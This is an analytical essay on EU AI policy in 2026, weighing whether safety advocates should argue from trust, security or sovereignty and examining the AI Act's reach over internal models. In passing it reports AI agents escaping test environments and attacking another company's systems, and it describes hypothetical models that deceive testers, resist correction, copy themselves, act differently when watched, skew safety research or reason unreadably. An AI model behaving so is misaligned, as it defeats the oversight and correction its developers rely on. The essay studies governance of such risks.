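They call for controlled studies that expose people to different framings. Researchers could give each person one randomly chosen argument and then ask whether she supports a particular rule. This could show whether mentioning extinction lowers support for testing powerful models. Maximum difference scaling can't show that, because everyone sees many messages and nobody gives an opinion on a rule.

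Officials may also react quite differently from citizens, because they read long documents for a living and those in the AI Office have a legal duty to think about systemic risk. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this audience. It combines automated text analysis with close reading of EU policy documents and media articles to trace how talk of AI risk shifted around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. It found an emphasis on cybersecurity, unequal computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at scale.

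Advocates who reframe their case borrow roughly this vocabulary. Cybersecurity fits the security argument, computing resources fit the sovereignty argument, and AI literacy has some connection with trust. "Risk at scale" is close to the Act's idea of systemic risk, so an advocate who used the phrase for loss of control would only be rewording the same concern.

Even so, the study supports premise 1 less than it might seem to. A topic can appear often in official documents without persuading officials. The documents also reflect what people have raised with officials. If advocates keep quiet about catastrophe, official documents will contain little about it, and the next advocate will read them and conclude that officials don't want to hear about it.

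To show that using terms the Commission already accepts helps a group get its way, researchers would have to compare groups that asked for the same rule but gave different reasons, and account for differences in money and access. A trade association with a large Brussels office probably both knows the Commission's preferred terms and gets its way more often, but the terms may not be the cause.

The events of 2026 are a rougher but more direct test, because people warned plainly of catastrophe and European officials had to respond.

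### Plain warnings in 2026

By the start of the year, the Commission was already paying for help from people who speak bluntly. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that in late 2025 the Commission awarded contracts to METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether AI could threaten catastrophic harm; EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI systems; and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the field. The work concerns "loss of control", which, according to the procurement records, "may result in large-scale safety or security threats".

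METR's head, Beth Barnes, had told a podcast earlier that year that listeners "should freak out", and that getting the benefits of AI sooner did not justify even a 1 percent risk of an AI takeover. The Commission evidently didn't disqualify METR over this. But the Commission needed technical skill to enforce a law it already had. A group asking for a stricter law has less to offer, and officials may be quicker to dismiss it.

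In February 2026 PauseAI met members of the European Parliament in Brussels to ask for a pause in the development of superintelligence. The only detailed account of the meeting is PauseAI's own, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control". PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called the AI Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence.

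By this account the members were receptive, and none of them laughed or walked out, as an advocate might fear they would after the Paris summit. Ondřej Kolář thanked Fournes "for sharing the worries I have". Brando Benifei repeated that loss of control was a real threat. Saskia Bricmont saw political momentum toward a moratorium, and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, supported a global approach.

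However, PauseAI had an incentive to report the friendliest remarks, and members who accept its invitation are probably more worried than their colleagues. The account names four of them in a Parliament of 720, and none promised a vote or an amendment. Participants also discussed autonomous weapons and job losses, with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute speaking about entry-level and managerial work. So even at a meeting PauseAI called to discuss superintelligence, some of the time went to concerns that more people share.

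Russell's bluntness also made him less accurate. He told the members that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. The International AI Safety Report, in the passage The Irish Times quotes, describes experts as divided, with some finding such outcomes plausible and others implausible.

A much more prominent warning came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a widely shared post. He wrote that people building AI firmly believed their models could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Euronews' *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026) took its title from his description of what the companies were doing.

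Officials in Brussels reacted calmly, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian news outlet Digi24. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helps lead the Parliament's monitoring of AI, said the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario in the AI Act. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, made the same point more drily. Benifei said Europe now had to apply the Act's duties in full. The Parliament scheduled a debate with the Commission on the extinction warnings for 30 September. The only openly scornful person in the report was Uljan Sharka, a businessman from the Italian AI company Domyn. He called Coxon's post ridiculous, but added that it gave the Commission's president a great chance to explain why the AI Act exists.

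The officials' calm about the warning that everyone might die doesn't prove premise 1, because they didn't dismiss the danger as imaginary but said the law covered it. Trump did discount such warnings that week. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he had no concerns about extinction.

The European answer was more useful to advocates who wanted strict enforcement of the Act, because it gave them a public commitment to hold officials to, than to those who wanted a pause. They were told that the matter was being dealt with, which Fournes had denied in February.

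Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, went a little further and responded to Coxon's warning by calling for global rules, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. She also pointed out there that the EU, unlike most of the world, obliges companies to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told Politico that he wanted an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Safety campaigners have often made the same comparison with nuclear technology.

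On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow the pace of AI development. By 16 September, nineteen months after the Paris summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was asking for the most advanced models to develop at a controlled pace (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post also covered the European response in *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*.

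### What governments did with the warnings

Governments then began to write proposals. In October Hungary circulated a paper proposing national contact points in case providers lose control of their models, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. In November Finland and Estonia sent a letter requesting EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* covers both documents. Finland and Estonia also called for investment in European frontier models as an economic priority, so their letter combined economic reasons that Brussels already accepts with a direct argument about risk.

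EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has long warned about the technology he helped create, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the results were mostly about money. Von der Leyen cited about €30 billion for seven large computing centres and an estimated €500 billion needed for European "tech sovereignty". António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, says in Report.az's *Costa* (2026) that they also discussed the risks and would return to AI in February 2027.

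On 1 December ministers met in Brussels, and several called for an international agreement. Hungary's minister, Zoltán Tanács, said AI could have extremely favourable effects but could also pose grave risks to humanity (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which summarises another Politico report, says he wanted the EU to speak with one voice and initiate the agreement itself. France's minister wanted Europe to help shape safety frameworks. Estonia's minister stressed propaganda and autonomous weapons, and Poland's minister asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks. Wildberger said Europe had to catch up with the leaders in advanced models.

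A headline about ministers calling for a safety pact is therefore accurate for some of them but overstates what the rest said. Virkkunen made the most forceful statement of the day. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), she told reporters that under the AI Act, providers may not keep developing, marketing or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would fully use its enforcement powers.

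### Advocates, incidents or company leaders?

These events came too close together for anyone to separate their effects cleanly. The content of what officials proposed gives some clues.

Arguing in terms Brussels already accepts fits the incidents best. After watching AI agents escape control and break into another company's systems, a government asks for contact points for when a provider loses control and an EU plan for serious incidents. Calea Europeană directly links the growing worry about Europe's readiness to that summer's incidents.

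Company leaders seem to have changed what politicians felt able to say. Von der Leyen's call for pacing followed Amodei's by four days, and UA.News reports that the ministers' discussion intensified after an essay by Amodei calling for slower development. Bricmont had noticed the pattern in February, before the incidents, when she told PauseAI's meeting that "the wake-up call is coming from CEOs themselves". A minister who repeats an AI company chief executive's warning is unlikely to look like a crank, although some listeners will suspect that the warning serves the company.

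Advocates are almost absent from the reports of September to December. Their influence is easier to see in earlier, less public work. McNamara and Regnier could answer Coxon calmly because the rules already covered loss of control, and advocates had worked on those rules for years. The contracts with METR also came before the July attack and Amodei's call, so neither can explain them. The Commission was taking loss of control seriously enough to pay for expertise when ministers hardly mentioned it.

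The reporting relies heavily on Politico. Digi24, UA.News and both articles in Calea Europeană draw on it, so their agreement about mood and causes is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be. The Hungarian, Greek and other national reports of the December meeting confirm what particular ministers said, but not their reasons.

On this evidence, premise 1 is too strong. In 2026 senior European officials heard plain talk of catastrophe, adopted it themselves and in a few cases proposed measures to match. The evidence better supports a narrower premise, that officials discount such talk when it comes from campaigners and nothing in the news supports it. But that isn't clearly a reason for advocates to change their arguments. It may equally be a reason to change who presents them, or to have a proposal ready for the week after an incident.

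Defenders of reframing can still reasonably answer that leaders can accept a danger in a speech without funding work on it. The leaders heard Hinton at Dublin, but the spending figures released afterwards were for computing centres. If competitiveness still decides where the money goes, advocates who want inspectors and test laboratories may need to show how these would help competitiveness, whatever ministers now believe about extinction.

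### Whether accepted reasons win the same rules

The December meeting also provided a good example in support of premise 2. According to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*, Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, argued that Europe will make full use of AI only if citizens believe governments can control it. He then proposed that the AI Office use the computing power of the EU's AI Factories, a network of AI supercomputing sites, to check the safeguards on AI systems without relying on the companies' assurances. His argument about public trust thus led him to propose independent testing, which is what AI safety advocates want.

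Papastergiou argued from safety as well as adoption, saying that governments can't leave companies to decide how much risk a society should bear. He also spoke at the same meeting as Tanács, so nobody can tell how persuasive the argument from trust would have been on its own. His idea is still only a proposal.

Trippenbach and colleagues defend premise 2 with a theory they call "spillover". Public anger about a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead legislators to require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would also help against much larger dangers. This form of bundling relies on institutions rather than on a second conversation. Trippenbach and colleagues compare it with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

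They acknowledge that it could fail if legislators stop at age limits or parental controls, which calm the public without building the capacity to deal with other problems. Papastergiou's other remarks that day suggest that this is a real possibility in Brussels. He was worried about children's emotional dependence on AI companions, and he thought targeted measures belonged in a separate law under negotiation, the "EU Kids Act". That law might protect children very well, but age checks on chatbots don't address the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen.

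The paper concludes that spillover depends on communicators who deliberately connect everyday harms to broader reforms. This condition is demanding because someone must keep campaigning for the wider rule after winning the measures that the accepted reason justifies, and must have another reason to continue. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible where the accepted reason and the catastrophic one support the same measure from the start, as they do for independent testing in Papastergiou's argument.

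### Whether motives stop mattering once a rule exists

Premise 3 does not hold for the duties on powerful AI models, because someone has to interpret them. It would hold for a speed limit, which needs no interpretation and protects a pedestrian whether the council adopted it for safety or to reduce noise. Under the rule Virkkunen describes, a provider may not continue with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and first the company and then the AI Office must decide what is unacceptable. An official who thinks the rule exists to build consumer confidence may accept a model that has never embarrassed anyone, while one concerned about loss of control would ask whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

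When officials reacted in September, they could say that the AI Act covered Coxon's scenario because the Code of Practice names loss of control. If the Code had discussed only trustworthy products for the single market, McNamara would have had a much weaker answer, and Benifei would have had no particular duty to ask the Commission to enforce the rules.

A defender of reframing can reply that the wording of the rules achieved this, not anyone's speeches. Advocates could insist on plain words in the legal text and still talk about trust in opinion articles and first meetings. This is probably the best form of premise 3. Supporters can keep their motives private as long as the danger is named in the rule itself and somebody is willing to explain why those words are there when others propose to cut them.

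## Which safeguards trust, security and sovereignty can justify

A rule keeps its substance under a new public reason only if that reason still calls for the same rule. One way to check is to imagine an official who accepts only one reason. For example, she might want people to trust AI but never have worried about losing control of it. Would she want a given safeguard, and how far would she want it to go?

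Six safeguards are worth testing in this way:

- Testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a computer network.
- Assessment of loss of control, which includes checking whether a model deceives its testers, resists correction or copies itself.
- Outside evaluation, in which people who don't work for the company examine the model.
- Incident reporting, so that the authorities learn quickly when something has gone seriously wrong.
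- Protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model.
- Oversight of internal models, which a company uses itself and hasn't released.

The duties in Article 55 of the AI Act cover testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and protection of weights. They don't include outside evaluation, although the Commission has begun to press companies on it. Lawyers disagree over whether the Act applies to internal models.

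The table rates how well each reason would support each safeguard on its own. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable reader could move several of them up or down a step.

| Safeguard | Trust | Security | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Weak: buyers mostly want to know whether a product works | Strong: tests show what attackers could do with the model | Partial: Europe would want its own knowledge of foreign models |
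| Assessment of loss of control | Partial: covers misbehaviour that users would notice | Partial: covers models that attack computers, but not harm without an attack | Weak: the developer's nationality makes no difference |
| Outside evaluation | Strong: buyers have little reason to rely on a company's own report | Partial: governments may prefer secret tests by national agencies | Partial: strong only if the evaluators are European |
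| Incident reporting | Partial: bad news can also lower trust | Strong for attacks and thefts, weak for other failures | Partial: strong for foreign companies |
| Protection of model weights | Weak: customers worry about their own data | Strong: thieves could run the model without safeguards | Divided: Europe also gains from models it can copy freely |
| Oversight of internal models | Weak: they have no customers | Partial: covers theft and attacks on others | Partial: covers foreign companies, if the EU can reach them |

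### Trust and the product on sale

The official case for trust is economic. The European Commission (2025) says in its published answers about the Act that AI's risks could slow its uptake by public authorities, businesses and citizens "due to the lack of trust". In December 2023, Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said in the Financial Times' *EU competition chief defends Artificial Intelligence Act after Macron's attack* that regulation "creates trust in the market", and that investment and use would follow.

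An official who reasons this way wants checks on the products people buy. Outside evaluation fits best, because a hospital has little reason to take a company's word about its own model. The idea also has support inside the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants third-party evaluators and adds that much of his proposal was already law in Europe.

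Trust justifies testing for dangerous capabilities much less well. A hospital buying a tool to read X-rays needs to know how often it misses a fracture, and it can't learn that from a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make nerve gas. *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal article on Mondaq, compares an AI system with a known use to an aircraft, and a general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. Passengers decide whether to trust the aircraft, but the engine can be dangerous before anyone knows which aircraft it will go into.

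Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its use. It would have imposed strict duties on software for screening job applicants but not on spam filters. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out that August, and lawmakers spent the next two years adding them. The proposal shows that lawmakers can set out to make AI products trustworthy without regulating the models underneath. It doesn't prove that an argument from trust leads to a law without such rules, since few companies sold general-purpose models in 2021.

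Customers may not ask for more than that. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, panellist Paula Goldman said organisations are slow to deploy AI because they don't know when to trust it. Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) reports that she added that the answer is "very different in medicine than it is for customer service". She proposed working out the right controls for each setting, but this would do little about a model that could help someone make a weapon regardless of the setting.

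Defenders of the trust argument can reply that one disaster would damage confidence in every AI product, including the harmless ones. That is a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities, but it will persuade only officials who already believe such a disaster could happen. To convince other officials, advocates have to describe the catastrophic risk they were trying not to mention.

Trust is also an awkward reason for incident reporting. A public register of failures would show people which products to avoid, but it might also put them off AI altogether. An official who measures success by public confidence may prefer companies to report in private, or to report only what customers would have noticed anyway.

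The argument also depends on the prediction that people will hold back from AI until someone has checked it. If firms and households adopt AI quickly while still telling pollsters they distrust it, the economic case for the checks weakens, even though the models would be just as dangerous as before.

### Security, with and without an attacker

Of the accepted reasons, security is the most useful to AI safety advocates. Anthropic's Mythos model illustrates the safeguards that security can justify. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it chose not to release it publicly and gave selected American companies access so that they could fix weaknesses in important software. Mythos had found thousands of such weaknesses. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of a corporate network attack simulation designed by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute published its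 test results within six days of the announcement.

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that the British response was fast and expert but lacked enforcement power, while the EU has that power but needs more experts. He wants Europe to combine expertise with enforcement power so that decisions such as the deployment of Mythos stay under public oversight. His case rests on cyberattacks and doesn't depend on extinction risk. An official who cared only about cyberattacks would still want capability tests, outside testers and some say over a model that the public can't buy.

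She would also want companies to protect their models' weights. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that AI agents' success rate on one set of cybersecurity tasks rose from 5 to 96 percent in about two years. It warns that a company's restraint with its own model helps only until openly published models catch up, because anyone can run those without guardrails. Whoever steals a model can do the same with it, so security is a very strong argument for protecting weights.

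Security is a weaker justification for safeguards when there is no attacker. Security specialists ask what a hostile person could do with a model, or do to it. Testing for those threats won't necessarily show whether the model behaves well only when it detects that people are watching. If a model helping with a company's safety research quietly skewed the results, a security team might see no reason to investigate, because nobody had broken in and nothing was missing.

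European officials sometimes use "security" more broadly. In August 2026 Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the most serious security threat from AI was people losing control of it, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkması ciddi güvenlik riski oluşturuyor*. Language may explain part of this, since Finnish has one word, *turvallisuus*, for both safety and security, as does German with *Sicherheit*. The distinction that English-speaking advocates carefully draw may hardly exist for the person they are briefing, so "security" would convey their concern better in some capitals than in London.

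Even so, Virkkunen's example was of models that escaped their test environments and harmed cybersecurity. The security argument easily covers loss of control when it ends in a cyberattack. An advocate who relies on this argument would still have to explain why a model that has attacked nobody needs the same attention.

The security argument also faces a legal difficulty, because Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to member states. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include public security, which supports an advocate who talks about protecting hospitals and power stations from attack. But the more she talks about spies and hostile armies, the more easily a minister can answer that this is a job for his own intelligence service, which might test models in secret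 and share nothing with the AI Office. The security argument doesn't rule out such secrecy, though it isn't inevitable, since Britain's institute sits in a civilian ministry and publishes its results.

### Sovereignty in two directions

Sovereignty is a good argument for making American and Chinese companies obey European rules. The Act already applies to providers "wherever based" who put their models on the EU market, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in a briefing. The argument especially supports incident reporting. If a foreign model fails badly, a government that values its independence will want the company to be legally required to report it, rather than having to learn about it from Washington or the newspapers.

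But the same argument works just as well for sparing European companies from strict rules. During the dispute of December 2023, President Macron complained that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but "we will regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". The Financial Times' report of his remarks described France as a centre for AI start-ups such as Mistral, then eight months old and valued at €2 billion. Macron and the Act's defenders both wanted Europe to decide its own future in AI, but they disagreed about whether strict rules would help.

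Concern for sovereignty can also lead people away from regulation altogether. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that Europe can't regulate its way out of dependence on the United States. It estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American technology, and compares American companies to a landlord whose tenants find it hard to enforce rules against him. A reader who accepts this argument will probably want Europe to build its own models before worrying about how to inspect them.

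Virkkunen combined both uses of the argument in October 2026. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and separate questions about copyright to about twenty. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. She also said the most important thing was to develop European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones.

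These aims can coexist, but speed makes safety harder. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, told the panel in India that the heads of leading companies say they want to take extra safety steps but feel unable to because of commercial and geopolitical competition. A European laboratory built in a hurry would add another competitor. Unless the rules applied to it in full, Europe could end up more independent but no safer. A model that its developers can't control is as dangerous in Paris as in San Francisco, so sovereignty is almost no justification for assessing the risk of losing control.

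Two of the three organisations that won the Commission's contracts for outside evaluation in late 2025, METR and EquiStamp, are American. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a related worry, that the EU depends so heavily on private infrastructure and expertise that the largest companies are helping to administer the rules meant for them. This is a good argument for training and paying European evaluators. Farrell reports that the AI Office's lead scientific adviser post, first advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026, and that the office's technology specialists work on yearly contracts for at most six years. An advocate could cite sovereignty to ask for better terms for AI Office staff. For now, an official who insisted on European evaluators might turn away some of the best-qualified people available.

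Supporters of sovereignty are also divided over model weights. European companies want to protect their secrets, but Europeans can run a model with published weights on their own machines without anyone's permission, and the developer can't later cut them off. CEPS notes that Europe's companies, public agencies and researchers already depend on openly published models, most of them American or Chinese. An official concerned only with independence might therefore want more weights published, while one concerned with security would want fewer.

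### Models that never leave the company

None of trust, security or sovereignty is a strong reason for overseeing internal models, just as none is for assessing loss of control. AI safety advocates care a great deal about this oversight because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception and similar behaviour, describes a particular concern about companies using models to design and train their successors. This could speed up progress so much that people could no longer understand, audit or control the result.

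The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made this a practical question. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Customers could not buy that model, so checks on products for sale might not have examined it.

Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, thinks the AI Act gives limited protection against such cases. As the news site PYMNTS summarizes his argument, the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, so an incident in a controlled test may not be covered. He sees a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, when a model is not part of the platform's service.

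Virkkunen has described the AI Act as reaching further. She told Yle in August that providers must assess risks continuously and that people must keep control at every stage of development. In December she said providers may not keep developing or using a model whose risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the duties apply throughout a model's life cycle. In October, however, she said the Act was meant to keep untested and dangerous systems off the market, which sounds more like product law. None of these reported remarks covers a model that no customer will ever use.

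Much of the disagreement with Huijts disappears when the question is about a particular model. If a company trains a model, uses it in-house for six months and then sells it, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) support Virkkunen, because the provider's duties cover those six months. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the first large pre-training run, the long stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The cycle continues through development, sale and use, and providers must assess risks and protect the model throughout. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* likewise says the duties apply from the start of pre-training. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI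 Models* (2025), a company can't escape them by calling a later version a new model, because further work by the same provider counts as part of the same life cycle.

Even here, Article 2(8) of the Act favours Huijts, because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research's *Internal deployment EU AI Act* includes pre-training among the exempt activities, although the Commission's guidelines start a model's life cycle there. Guidelines can't override an article, so the EU's courts would have to decide how the two fit together. In practice, the company may also say during the six months that it hasn't yet decided whether to sell the model.

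The wording of the Act seems at first to exclude a model that a company never sells. The Act applies to an AI system once a company puts it into service, including for its own use, but to a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market. Its definition of such models also leaves out those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Pistillo argues that the Act's duties on models can apply to a company's own model even if nobody outside the company has used it. To be useful in-house, a model needs software that connects it to tools and data, and the model and software together make up an AI system. The company puts that system into service when its staff begin to use it. Under Recital 97 of the Act, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market,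 and the duties then apply.

This may well be right, but the recital also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to offering others a product or service, as long as this doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research assistant fits this exception. The Commission could answer that a model that writes the code for next year's chatbot is essential to a product. According to Pistillo, the guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market, but the exception presumably still applies.

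A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. On his reading, a small model that researchers train to lie so that they can study lying would be exempt, but a model that helps to design the next product would not. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and that some research serves both science and product development. OpenAI's description of its model as a "research model" does not settle whether the exemption covers it.

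Whether the Act applies also depends on location. If a company's staff in Dublin use an internal coding assistant, that use has a clear connection to the EU. If the staff and computers are all in California and nobody in Europe uses the model's output, the Act would probably not apply even on Pistillo's reading.

Huijts therefore seems too pessimistic about models on their way to market, but the broad reading remains unproven for models that never reach it. Pistillo, whose memorandum is a preprint awaiting review, calls the question open. Andrš advises companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house.

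California's lawmakers avoided most of this argument by being explicit. Pistillo notes that the state's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. This one comparison can't show that laws about catastrophe cover internal models and laws about trustworthy products don't. The EU also had a separate reason to write a law about products, because its main power to pass such rules is its power to regulate the single market. Advocates who spoke more bluntly about catastrophe would probably still have got a law about the market but, unlike an official concerned only with trust, they would have had a reason to ask for a provision like California's.

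### Whether partial reasons add up

People can argue for safeguards on several grounds at once, as Virkkunen did in October. Besides European independence, she mentioned companies that rush under-tested products to market, developers who had lost control of their own services, cyberattacks, and the possible future danger of biological weapons or of terrorists with advanced models. Benifei also gave several reasons in India. In a rough transcript of the session, he says the Code of Practice is meant to prevent "existential risks, but also we call them systemic risks". He then mentions misinformation, cyberbullying and crime, and says the objective is to build trust among citizens.

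A combination like this works well for most of the safeguards in the table. Security is a strong reason to test capabilities, protect weights and report attacks, and trust is a strong reason for outside evaluation. An advocate who uses both can argue sincerely for all four safeguards without mentioning extinction.

Safeguards against loss of control are harder to justify on these grounds. Trust covers misbehaviour that users notice, and security covers models that break into computers. Even together, they don't cover a model that pleases its users, attacks nobody and misleads its developers. Sovereignty doesn't fill this gap, and it may weaken the case for safeguards if a European company asks for an exemption.

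Defenders of reframing also reply that the legal text already fills this gap. A company that signs the Code must assess loss of control, however advocates made their case to officials. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Unless someone reopens or weakens these provisions, advocates can argue from trust in public and rely on the text to cover the risks that argument leaves out.

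This answer is convincing for models that reach the market. It even gives the AI Office a partial view of what happens inside companies, because signatories must report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI.

The words "loss of control" in the Code are of little use for a model that a company never sells if the Act doesn't apply to that model. Advocates would have to persuade the Commission or lawmakers to say clearly that it does, and explain why Europe should care about a model with no customers. They could point to the attack on Hugging Face, which might be enough for many officials. If officials asked why the rule should also cover internal models that have never attacked anyone, advocates would have to talk about losing control.

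## Mission drift and the Europe 2031 scenario

An advocate who argues from sovereignty in public and relies on the Code of Practice for the rest of her aims has to remember both what her public argument supports and what she actually wants. Critics of reframing doubt that an organisation can do this for years. They predict mission drift, a gradual change in an organisation's goals that it did not choose and would not have endorsed at the start.

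### Drift, tactics and changes of mind

A group that stops writing about extinction and writes instead about what hospitals need from AI hasn't drifted from its mission if it still asks for outside tests of powerful models. The change of tactics can still look like drift to observers.

An honest change of mind is harder to distinguish from drift, because the group's requests do change. The same group might conclude that American companies will ignore European testing rules until Europe has some power over them, and so ask for that power first. Its founders might well agree if they saw the same evidence. The American charity now known as the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, then took up birth defects after a vaccine succeeded in the 1950s. Few charities change their purpose so completely, but this wasn't drift, because its leaders chose the new purpose openly and for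 a clear reason.

New requests alone therefore don't show drift. It also matters whether anyone decided to make them, what reason they gave, and whether that reason covers everything that changed, because a group with a good reason for one change can easily make a second without examining it.

### How a borrowed reason could change an organisation

The supposed mechanism has five steps. A hypothetical think tank, founded by people who worry about losing control of AI, illustrates how each step might look and what evidence would establish it.

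1. The think tank borrows a reason. It starts to argue from European sovereignty. To show that the reason is borrowed, a critic would need earlier work by the same people in which sovereignty hardly mattered.
2. New people listen. Economics ministries and investors begin to invite its staff. Meeting registers and event programmes could show this.
3. Some of the new people pay for the work or join it. A foundation interested in competitiveness funds two posts, and the applicants care about competitiveness too. Accounts and hiring records would have to show that the money and staff came because of the new argument.
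4. The think tank measures success by their approval. Its board counts citations in Commission strategies and stops asking whether any model is safer. Only board papers, internal targets or former staff could confirm this.
5. The requests change. The next report asks for computing centres and mentions testing in an annex. Anyone can compare the two sets of recommendations, but a critic would also have to show that nobody weighed the change on its merits.

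Outsiders can most easily see the first and last steps, but a change of mind would explain those steps just as well. Evidence of the fourth step would settle most cases, though there is rarely a public record of it.

Researchers who study organisations call the pressure in the middle of this sequence resource dependence. A body that relies on outsiders for money or access tends to adapt to what they want. This makes drift plausible among AI policy groups, many of which depend on grants and invitations, but it doesn't show that any particular group has drifted. A group can protect itself, for example by writing down at the start which policy requests it will not give up.

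### A story about Europe losing its say

The most common example in this part of the dispute is Europe 2031, a fictional scenario published on 11 June 2026. It is about 18,000 words long and came out a week after the Commission presented a package of measures on tech sovereignty, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, for The Parliament Magazine, that it was widely discussed in Brussels technology circles within two weeks.

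Europe 2031's *About* (2026), the scenario's FAQ, names seven authors, all writing in a personal capacity. Several have worked on AI safety. Philip Fox, of the KIRA Center in Berlin, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. Lily Stelling researches technical AI governance and is affiliated with an Oxford institute in that field. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at Arq, the foundation that took over the advanced AI programme of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

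Of the other three, Stan van Baarsen and Michiel Bakker co-wrote a national AI plan for the Netherlands, and Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund and advises the German government. Bakker is also a researcher at Google DeepMind. Tom Chivers, a writer, turned the group's dry draft into a story. An eighth researcher, Maximilian Negele, is not on the June list, but in the Tech Policy Press podcast *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Jahangir (2026) introduces him as a co-author. Negele said he had left a job leading research on European AI at RAND partly to work on the project.

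The story follows Caroline, a young policy officer at the Commission, and a friend who has gone to Silicon Valley to start a company. Up to mid-2026 it retells real events, such as the Paris summit and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Then the fiction begins:

- In 2027 an openly available model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware. Organisations that had switched early to European AI have weaker defences and pay the ransoms. The United States and China then ban open models at the frontier.
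- In 2028 AI stops reasoning in language that people can read, which breaks the tools regulators had relied on for oversight. The AI Office is busy with proceedings against two American developers and can't respond. Washington also forces the Netherlands to cut exports to China by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips.
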